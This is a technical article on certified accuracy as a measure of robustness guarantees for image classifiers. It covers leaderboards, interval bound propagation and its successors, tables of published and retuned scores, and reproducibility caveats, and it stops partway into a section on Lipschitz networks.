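# Certified accuracy leaderboards as a measure of progress in robustness guarantees

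## What certified accuracy measures and how the leaderboards are compiled

Certified accuracy is a score for image classifiers. It gives the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change to the image, up to a stated size, can alter the label. Machine learning researchers use it to compare methods of building neural networks with robustness guarantees, and public tables rank the published results on standard image collections. The main one is the SoK leaderboard, which accompanies Li, Xie and Li's *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey that security conferences publish.)

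### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two groups that described the problem independently in 2013. One showed that an attacker can evade a classifier by solving a minimization problem to find a harmful change. The other found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Such changes seldom arise by chance but are easy to compute, so a classifier's robustness depends on how it handles the worst change within some limit, and its average performance on noisy images is a poor guide to that.

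The limit needs a unit. Scale every pixel value to between 0 and 1, and an image becomes a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The images that an attacker may substitute for the original x₀ then form a ball around it, B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}, where ε is the radius. Most of the tables measure the distance in one of two norms. For a change δ with entries δ₁ to δ_d:

- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ|
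- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value in the image at the same time, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under ℓ2, all the changes share a single budget. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a budget of 0.25 allows a change of 0.25 to one value, or of about 0.0045 (a little over one brightness step) to all of them. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters. The ball and that assumption together make up the threat model, which defines what an attacker can do.

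Most of the comparison uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and networks usually take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Some methods cannot handle that many, so researchers test them on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64. The tables also cover MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which scores are much higher.

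### Why researchers wanted proofs

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training so that it learns to resist. The attack only approximates the worst case, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness. Other defenses clean up the input or try to detect tampering. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern common to these defenses, in which researchers propose a defense, show that it holds against known attacks, and then see stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

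The measured robustness of a fixed network depends on the attack used. AI-secure's *Provable Training and Verification Approaches Towards Robust Neural Networks*, the 2020 predecessor of the SoK leaderboard, quotes figures from a public challenge to break one CIFAR-10 network at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. An attack without access to the network's weights reduced its accuracy to 63.39%, and an attack with full access, submitted in August 2019, reduced it to 44.03%. Neither figure shows how much further a later attack could reduce the accuracy. A proof that covers every point in the ball around an input holds against any later attack within that ball.

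### Four accuracies

Take a classifier f, a radius ε, and N test images x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N. Four shares of those N images matter:

- Clean accuracy counts the images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ.
- Empirical robust accuracy counts those that are correct and for which the attacks actually tried found no x in B(xᵢ, ε) with f(x) ≠ yᵢ.
- True robust accuracy counts those with f(x) = yᵢ for every x in B(xᵢ, ε).
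- Certified accuracy counts those that are correct and for which someone has proved that f(x) = yᵢ throughout B(xᵢ, ε).

They come in a fixed order: certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean. If a proof is valid, the image it covers really is robust, so the certified images are a subset of the robust ones. No attack can succeed on a robust image, so the robust images are in turn a subset of those that survive attack. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, a paper on training robust networks, state the same bracket and use both ends of it, because computing the middle quantity exactly is intractable in general. (For a probabilistic certificate the first inequality holds only with high confidence.)

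Both ends of the bracket come from bounds on the same quantity, the margin. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. For the correct class y and a rival class y′, the margin is the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_y′(x) over all x in the ball. If the margin is above zero for every rival, the label cannot change. An attack searches for a point where the difference is negative, and any point it tries gives an upper bound on the margin. A verifier, a program that tries to prove stability, computes a lower bound and checks whether it is positive. Li and colleagues call a verifier complete if its failure to prove stability means that an adversarial example exists. Complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time. On large networks, researchers use incomplete verifiers, which are faster but fail to prove stability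 for some robust images.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. A strong attack changes the label on 240 of those, and a verifier proves that the label is stable for 430 of the remaining 560. Clean accuracy is then 80%, empirical robust accuracy 56% and certified accuracy 43%. True robust accuracy lies between 43% and 56%, because the other 130 images have neither a proof nor a successful attack. If a better attack breaks 30 of these 130 and a better verifier proves 50 of them, the range narrows to between 48% and 53%. Certified accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the network is just as robust as before.

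The 200 misclassified images can have certificates too. If the network takes a frog for a bird and a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters that answer, the proof is valid even though the answer is wrong. Brau and colleagues make this point about certificates in general. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates do for security, adds that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input the network classifies differently, but doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the starting image. Certified accuracy can leave out wrong answers because the test set has labels. Someone running the classifier on new images has no labels, and so cannot tell which certificates belong to correct answers.

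### The SoK leaderboard

Nearly all the ranked results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from three families of methods. Certified training, mostly by interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer and trains the network so that a verifier can later prove it stable. 1-Lipschitz networks consist of layers whose output never changes by more than their input does, so a radius can be calculated directly from the gap between the top two scores. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image and uses the vote to calculate a radius that holds with a stated probability.

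The leaderboard gives each combination of dataset, norm and radius its own table. In September 2025 there were eighteen. Ten of them cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms:

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Ranked results | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
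| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.25 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 2.0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Deterministic certificates account for most results in the ℓ∞ tables and at the smallest ℓ2 radius, while nearly all the other results are probabilistic certificates from smoothing. The few probabilistic ℓ∞ results are converted from ℓ2 certificates. In d dimensions, an ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, so a proof for the first also covers the second.

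Each row gives a paper's title, certified accuracy, type of certificate, venue and sometimes a comment. The maintainers take the accuracy from the paper and do not rerun the method. They include a probabilistic result only if its confidence is at least 99.9%, and they show preprints in grey. The table has no column for clean accuracy, training data, network size or amount of computation, though a comment may mention that a method used extra data.

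Scores copied from papers can be imprecise, because the maintainers read several smoothing results off published curves. For one 2019 paper, at ℓ2 radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the current leaderboard lists 60%, read off a curve, while AI-secure lists 61%. The scores can also be hard to compare. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) found that papers on certified training often use different training schedules and under-tuned settings. Some gaps in the ranking are tiny compared with errors of this kind. Second and third place on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 are 40.39% and 40.06%, a difference of 33 images in 10,000.

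The best known result for a setting is also sometimes missing from its table. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, or about 0.14, the leading entry is 78.1%. The table for the larger radius 0.25 has an entry at 81%, and a proof that covers 0.25 also covers 0.14, so the best result at the smaller radius is at least 81%. The maintainers explain in a note under the table that they leave out such implied results to avoid duplication.

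### Upkeep

Anyone can propose a new result by submitting a change to a data file in the project's public code repository, which a maintainer then reviews. Coverage therefore depends on someone submitting each result. In September 2025, the newest conference papers on the leaderboard came from ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference held in May of that year. The leaderboard still marked the 78.1% entry as a preprint, although it had appeared at the same conference. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a 1-Lipschitz network as the new state of the art at another leading conference, but the leaderboard did not include it.

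New results have continued to appear. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) gives higher certified accuracy than earlier methods for standard networks in every setting it tests. Yet some authors still treat the SoK figures as the record to beat. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (May 2026) uses them as baselines and reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three radii. Because the SoK list is so far out of date, beating its figures is easier than beating the best current methods. For 2025 and 2026, the papers themselves are a better record than the list.

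### The benchmark that the survey's authors ran themselves

The SoK website also hosts a benchmark, which is easy to confuse with the leaderboard. For the benchmark, Li and his co-authors ran the methods on their own machines under common conditions. Its page on deterministic methods, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, covers 17 verifiers and seven network designs, which range on CIFAR-10 from 50 neurons to about 230,000. Every verifier is tested on the same 100 randomly chosen test images per dataset, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. If a verifier runs out of time, the image counts as not robust. A standard attack on the same images gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

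The benchmark holds the networks fixed, so it can separate the quality of a proof from the quality of a network, which the leaderboard cannot do. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the smallest adversarially trained network classifies 33 of the 100 images correctly, and 22 of those survive the attack. Li and colleagues report that two complete verifiers certify 19 of them, several faster verifiers certify 15, and interval bound propagation certifies none. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a score of 0% may only mean that the verifier was too loose or too slow.

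But with only 100 images, a score of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with half a point on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The largest adversarially trained network classifies 72.25% of the full set correctly and 66% of the sample. So the benchmark is good for comparing verifiers on the same images, but the leaderboard is better for tracking how much the best scores have improved, even though it includes numbers borrowed from other sources.

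### A test for a progress measure

To measure progress in guarantees, certified accuracy should rise when guarantees improve and only then, but it can fail on both counts. In 2020 the highest figure that AI-secure listed for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was 39.88%, with a warning that the result might not be reproducible. The code seemed to ignore normalization, the rescaling of pixel values before they enter a network. Such an error can make the certified radius on the actual image smaller than the stated 8/255. The next entry, at 37.4%, used a slightly smaller radius and only 500 of the 10,000 test images. The entry below that, at 33.06%, had neither problem. Much of the apparent lead at the top of the table may therefore not have reflected better guarantees.

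Conversely, a large advance may not change the scores in the tables. Suppose a new method raises the certified ℓ2 radius of every correctly classified CIFAR-10 image from 0.3 to 0.9. The scores at 0.25 and 1.0 would not change. The average certified radius over the test images would increase, and some papers report that number instead. AI-secure promised a table for it in 2020, but five years later the leaderboard still had none.

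## Interval bound propagation and its scores under ℓ∞ perturbations

Most of the deterministic ℓ∞ results for CIFAR-10 come from interval bound propagation (IBP) or training methods that build on it. IBP computes a lower bound on the margin by carrying ranges of possible values through the network, from the pixels to the margin. Of the methods for computing such a bound, it requires the least computation.

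### Bounds for one layer at a time

The networks in this section are ReLU networks, which alternate affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer takes the previous layer's output vector a and computes Wa + b, where training sets the weight matrix W and the vector of constants b. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, are affine layers with a particular pattern of weights. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

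An ℓ∞ ball is already a set of ranges, since each pixel can take any value within ε of its original. IBP is much less suited to the ℓ2 norm. As Mao and colleagues point out, a box that encloses an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, because the whole perturbation could fall on any single pixel.

Describe each range by its centre μ and its half-width r. An affine layer turns them into:

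- μ′ = Wμ + b
- r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A neuron's output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom, so each input adds its half-width times the absolute value of its weight to the half-width of the output's range. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies the ReLU to the two ends of the range.

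For example, two pixels both have value 0.5, ε = 0.1, and a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and constant 0.2. The neuron's centre is 2(0.5) − 3(0.5) + 0.2 = −0.3 and its half-width is 2(0.1) + 3(0.1) = 0.5. Its value therefore lies between −0.8 and 0.2 before the ReLU, and between 0 and 0.2 after it.

IBP gives a better bound on the margin between the correct class and a rival if the subtraction of their scores is merged into the last affine layer, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). The alternative is to subtract the rival's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest. Suppose the last layer receives one number a between 0 and 3, the correct class scores 2a + 1 and the rival scores a. Subtracting the separate bounds gives 1 − 3 = −2, which doesn't rule out the rival scoring higher. Merging first gives a margin of a + 1, which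 is at least 1, so the rival cannot overtake the correct class.

### Where IBP is loose

Each IBP step is sound, meaning that the true value always lies inside the computed range. But the ranges contain no information about how neurons depend on each other. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, but IBP finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, treats them as unrelated, and returns a range from −1 to 1.

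Real networks have thousands of neurons that depend on the same pixels, so this kind of error enters at every layer and later layers magnify it. Mao and colleagues cite earlier results that the error grows exponentially with depth. For a network without special training, the final range is usually far too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

CROWN, a verification method from 2018, keeps some of the lost information by bounding each neuron with straight lines in place of constants. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u and the two have the same sign, the ReLU is either always zero or always equal to z, and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

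s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

CROWN starts at the margin and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a lower bound c·x + d that is linear in the pixels x. The smallest value of this bound over the ℓ∞ ball around x₀ is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in c. Because the pixels appear only at the end, terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel.

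In the toy network, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. With s = ½, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by symmetry at least −½, so the range is half as wide as IBP's. Setting s to 0 or 1 gives no improvement over IBP. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains why such approximations are safe. The shape around each ReLU contains every value the real neuron can take, and affine layers preserve that containment. The network's real outputs are therefore a subset of the approximate ones, so a margin that is positive across the approximate set is also positive for every real output.

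A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Branch-and-bound picks an unstable neuron and treats negative and positive inputs to it separately. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. One split is enough for the toy network, because the difference is x − x = 0 for x ≥ 0 and 0 − 0 = 0 for x ≤ 0. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example. With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

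Researchers therefore set a time limit for each image. Mao and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds, and De Palma allows 600, down from 1,800 in an earlier paper. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes a typical sequence. An attack runs first, and any image it causes the network to misclassify needs no further work. The remaining images go through IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn, and branch-and-bound then spends up to 400 seconds on each image still uncertified. At ε = 2/255, the whole CIFAR-10 test set took about three days on part of one high-end graphics processor. De Palma's verification runs on downscaled ImageNet took up to 12 days, and he notes that such verifiers are too slow to check images one by one in a real-time system.

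The choice among the strongest verifiers makes little difference to the score. Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound programs on the same CIFAR-10 networks, and their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at radius 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

### Training a network on its own bounds

Certified training makes the bounds part of what the network learns. Ordinary training minimizes a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an image with margins m₁, m₂, … over the rival classes, this is

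L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which is close to zero when all margins are large and rises as any of them falls. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced large-scale IBP training in 2018, replaced the margins with the lower bounds that IBP computes for them. Write m̲ for these bounds. Since the loss rises as margins fall, L(m̲) is at least as high as the loss on the worst image in the ball. Lowering it forces the network towards weights for which even the crude IBP bounds are good enough for a proof. A training step costs about twice as much as in ordinary training.

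The bounds are very wide at the start of training. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and its weights have a typical size of 0.03, its interval is 30 times as wide as those of its inputs, and the next layer multiplies the width again. IBP training therefore begins with ε = 0 and increases it to the target over many passes through the data.

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses IBP for the ranges inside the network and CROWN's backward substitution only for the final margin. Its bounds are tighter than IBP's, and training with it takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. This figure includes a shortcut by Xu and colleagues, who computed one bound for the whole loss instead of one for each class.

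In 2021, Shi and colleagues returned to plain IBP and improved its training procedure. They rescaled the initial weights so that the ranges grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and added a warm-up penalty to control how many neurons are active, inactive or unstable. They also put batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using their average and spread over a batch of images, before every ReLU. These changes shortened the warm-up and raised the scores, and later IBP-based methods have kept them. In several settings, plain IBP was a better basis for training than CROWN-IBP, even though its bounds are looser.

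### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on IBP bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy. The methods since 2023 relax the objective by mixing the IBP bound with the result of an attack. The attack result understates the worst case, so the mixture is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), computes IBP bounds for only a small box inside the ball of radius ε. It first runs an attack to search the ball for an adversarial image, then draws a box of radius λε around that image, shifting the box if necessary to keep it within the ball. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. In their tuned versions, Mao and colleagues use λ = 0.1 at radius 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255.

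In 2024 De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed more direct mixtures. Let m_adv be the margins on the attacked image and α a number between 0 and 1. Two of their losses are:

- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) L(m_adv) + α L(m̲)
- CC-IBP: L((1 − α) m_adv + α m̲)

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss, with weight α on the IBP term, while CC-IBP averages the margins in the same way and then computes one loss. For example, with a single rival class, a margin of 3 under attack and an IBP bound of −20, setting α = 0.01 gives an MTL-IBP loss of about 0.25. The averaged margin for CC-IBP is 2.77, so its loss is about 0.06. With α = 0.5, the losses are about 10 and 8.5, and the IBP bound dominates both. De Palma and his co-authors call a loss "expressive" if a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss, and they argue that this flexibility produces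 good results.

The best value of α depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, and 0.5 for both at 8/255. The network therefore trains almost entirely on attacked images at 2/255, with a small contribution from the IBP bounds, but largely on those bounds at 8/255, as the methods of 2018 to 2021 did.

Networks that train with so little weight on IBP need a strong verifier afterwards. Mao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by certifying the same networks with three verifiers:

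| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch-and-bound | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network has the best score in the table when verified with branch-and-bound, but it would have the worst with the IBP verifier. The networks remain manageable for branch-and-bound because few of their neurons are unstable, between 1.5% and 3.4% for MTL-IBP and between 1.0% and 1.3% for IBP. The rise in scores at this radius thus came from both training and verification, because better verifiers made it possible to train networks that the older ones could not have certified.

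### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher. Such a teacher has higher clean accuracy and resists attacks better than a certified network, though its certified accuracy is close to zero.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last affine layer. For each feature it mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the student's IBP bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP:

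- lower end: (1 − α) h(x_adv) + α h̲
- upper end: (1 − α) h(x_adv) + α h̄

Here h(x_adv) is the feature on the attacked image, and h̲ and h̄ are its IBP bounds. For each of the w features, CC-Dist takes the bound further from the teacher's value on the clean image and squares the distance between them. The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus 5/w times the sum of these squares. At 2/255, when De Palma replaced the robust teacher with one given ordinary training, clean accuracy barely changed but certified accuracy dropped from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the result with no teacher.

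AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applies distillation to the predicted class probabilities and leaves the IBP term alone:

(1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L(m̲).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. Minimizing it trains the student in the same way as adversarial training that uses the teacher's probabilities as labels instead of the usual 100% for the correct class.

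The paper suggests that the softer target makes the task easier. If the teacher assigns 80% probability to "frog" and 10% to "bird", the attack term is at its minimum when the student's scores for the two differ by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A loss with hard labels instead keeps falling as the margin grows. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments test the method as a whole and do not isolate the effect of the finite target.

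### The scores from 2018 to 2026

The table gives published certified accuracy for ReLU networks. Wong and colleagues produced the 2018 entry by training networks on linear bounds, before IBP training became common. Balunovic and Vechev reached 60.5% in 2020 by running attacks on the ranges inside the network. IBP-R (2022) combines adversarial training with a penalty on how loosely the bounds enclose each unstable ReLU.

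| Year | Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear bounds | 21.78% | 53.89% | – |
| 2019 | IBP | 32.04% | 50.02% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 33.06% | 53.97% | – |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with the shortcut | 33.38% | – | 8.73% |
| 2020 | Attacks inside the network | – | 60.5% | – |
| 2021 | IBP with short warm-up | 34.97% | 52.85% | – |
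| 2022 | IBP-R | 27.55% | 61.97% | – |
| 2023 | SABR | 35.13% | 62.84% | – |
| 2024 | Mixed losses, best of each | 35.44% | 63.78% | 13.30% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 35.52% | 64.60% | 13.96% |
| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 35.84% | 65.08% | – |

As of late 2026, the last two CIFAR-10 figures, 35.84% and 65.08%, still appear to be the highest for ReLU networks. SortNet, which uses a 1-Lipschitz design instead, scored higher at 8/255, reaching 40.39% in 2022.

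Scores in the two CIFAR-10 columns rose in quite different ways. At 8/255, IBP training added about ten points in a single step, and fixes made from 2019 to 2021 added three more. Later work has added 0.87 points, or 87 images in 10,000. At 2/255, pure IBP did not help at first, and the 2019 and 2021 scores were below the 2018 score. The large gains came when researchers combined bounds with attacks. IBP-R shows the difference most clearly, scoring well above plain IBP at 2/255 but more than seven points below it at 8/255.

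On downscaled ImageNet, the score has more than doubled since 2019. CC-Dist's 13.96% comes from one run, and its average over six runs is 14.12%. The score is still low, with about one image in seven both correctly classified and certified against a perturbation of one brightness step per colour value. Clean accuracy is only about 28%, since the task has a thousand classes and the network is fairly small.

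### What remains after retuning

Published scores are hard to compare because they come from different training, settings and verifiers. To remove these differences, Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one code library, CTBench, and tuned each on the same seven-layer network.

Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. Some programs computed the averages from only part of a batch, and some updated them several times within one training step. Models trained with many of the published settings overfit, doing much better on the training images than on new ones, so Mao and colleagues adjusted a penalty on large weights until the difference mostly disappeared.

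The next table compares the published CIFAR-10 scores with the retuned ones. The averages are over three training runs with different random seeds, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 2/255, average | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned | 8/255, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
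| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 33.38% | 32.59% | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.13% | 35.34% | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.44% | 35.41% | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

At 2/255, the mixed losses' improvement from the mid-fifties to about 64% is well established. Retuning helped IBP more than MTL-IBP, but MTL-IBP's lead only fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, and the remaining gap is many times the variation between runs. The stronger verifier can account for up to 1.8 points of IBP's improvement, the difference between 54.22% and 55.99% in the earlier table. De Palma's separate code gives similar results, with four-run averages of 63.54% for SABR and 63.21% for MTL-IBP.

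Retuned MTL-IBP also outperforms retuned IBP on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 images in 200 classes, with certified accuracy of 27.73% against 19.82% at radius 1/255. Mao and colleagues did not test downscaled ImageNet, so the 6.13% for IBP in 2019 has had no comparable correction. Retuning raised IBP by about two points on TinyImageNet, and a similar correction on downscaled ImageNet would account for less than half of the rise to 14%.

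At 8/255, the advantage nearly vanishes. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP falls from 0.47 points to 0.13, and the averages differ by 0.24 points, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18. SABR's average is slightly below IBP's. This is unsurprising, since the tuned settings of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.7 bring both methods close to IBP. A better verifier would also make little difference. Of the retuned MTL-IBP network's answers, 36.02% survive attack and 35.41% already have certificates, which leaves at most 0.61 points to gain.

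At 8/255, the newer methods did improve clean accuracy. Retuned IBP reaches 48.51% and retuned MTL-IBP 54.28%, a gain of almost six points with no loss of guarantees. Someone using the classifier would notice that gain, but a table that ranks by certified accuracy alone shows the two methods as practically tied. Both are still far below the 91.27% clean accuracy that the same seven-layer network reaches with ordinary training.

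Researchers can partly choose how much clean accuracy a method gives up. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, reducing the weight on the IBP term at first raised both clean and certified accuracy. Reducing it further kept raising clean accuracy, but certified accuracy collapsed. A single score per method shows only one of these possible trade-offs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective hyperparameter optimization, which searches for the settings that give the best trade-offs between several goals.

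Mao and colleagues also compared six methods at 8/255 to see whether they certify different images. They found 2,268 test images that all six networks certify and 5,206 that none certifies. If the networks had succeeded or failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. Methods with nearly equal scores therefore mostly certify the same images, and the newer methods have not added a large group of newly certified ones.

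### Tuning on the test images

A test set gives a fair estimate only if it has played no part in designing the network. De Palma reports that he tuned "directly on the evaluation sets" to keep the comparison fair, and he lists the papers on IBP, CROWN-IBP, the short warm-up, SABR and the mixed losses, as well as CTBench, as having done the same. This treats the methods alike only if researchers tried a similar number of settings for each. Even then, all the scores are likely to be somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because the researchers picked the settings that happened to do well on these 10,000.

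Published figures have often involved a second selection. According to Mao and colleagues, the earlier papers reported only the best result from three random seeds. Their own main scores use one fixed seed, so the averages in the table above are a useful check.

Selection of this kind cannot explain a gap of eight points, but it could explain much of the rise in the record at 8/255 since 2021. De Palma's six-run averages at that radius are 35.05% for CC-Dist and 34.89% for CC-IBP, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.50 and ±0.39 points. The difference of 0.16 points is well within those intervals, and he describes the robustness results as roughly unchanged. Adding a teacher to SABR or MTL-IBP at this radius gave slightly lower averages. The 35.52% for CC-Dist in the table of scores comes from the first of the six runs, which happened to be 0.47 points above the average, a difference more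 than half as large as the whole rise in the record since 2021.

De Palma's evidence is stronger at 2/255, where CC-Dist averages 64.43% and CC-IBP 63.51%, with intervals of about a quarter of a point that do not overlap. On downscaled ImageNet the averages are 14.12% and 13.56%, again with separate intervals. Clean accuracy rises by one to just over two points in all of these settings. The teacher therefore helps at small radii in De Palma's own code.

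### A rerun that gave a lower score

AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist depends on which CC-Dist score is used. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a rerun of CC-Dist in the CTBench library, with the same teacher, training procedure and verifier as AD-CERT. At 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.80% of the images in this rerun and AD-CERT certified 65.20%. The abstract's claim of an improvement of "up to 5.40 percentage points" is based on that difference. CC-Dist's published score is 64.60%, and AD-CERT's lead over it is less than one point.

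The paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. The rerun used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. Because the two most important ones, α and the penalty on large weights, were the same as in De Palma's work, the paper names the teacher as the main remaining difference. De Palma used a teacher trained for only 30 passes through the data, and the rerun's teacher was trained on a much longer schedule. In a separate test at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81% across four teachers, and the short schedules did better.

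There may be other causes. De Palma's code computes the batch-normalization averages on attacked images, whereas CTBench computes them on clean ones, and Mao and colleagues found that details of this kind affect the scores. The rerun network nearly matched the original in clean accuracy (81.04% against 81.55%) and in accuracy under attack (69.97% against 70.71%). Its certified accuracy was lower mainly because more test images survived the attack but had no certificate, about 10% compared with about 6% for the original.

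The rerun shows that changes that hardly affect CC-Dist's accuracy under attack can shift its certified accuracy by almost five points, about five times the improvement De Palma measured over CC-IBP. This makes the order of the top methods at 2/255 uncertain, though their published scores are all well above plain IBP's. The rerun does not show that the published 64.60% was wrong.

AD-CERT's own score at 8/255 needs similar care, because the paper chose its teacher on the same images that supply the score. It tried four teachers on CIFAR-10, obtained 35.21%, 35.61%, 35.60% and 35.84%, and used the last for its headline result. Three runs with different seeds then averaged 35.78%, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the score was not a lucky run. The gain over the 34.99% average for retuned IBP is about 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs but includes any advantage from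 how the teacher was chosen. An independent retuning, with the teacher chosen on separate images, would show how much of the gain is real.

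## Lipschitz-constrained networks and their scores

At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, SortNet still leads the best ReLU network by more than four points in certified accuracy. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz, so its certified radius follows from the gap between its two highest scores. The forward pass that classifies an image already produces these scores, so certification doesn't require a verifier to search for a proof, which may take minutes with branch-and-bound.

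### From score gap to radius

Let F be the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all images x and x′.

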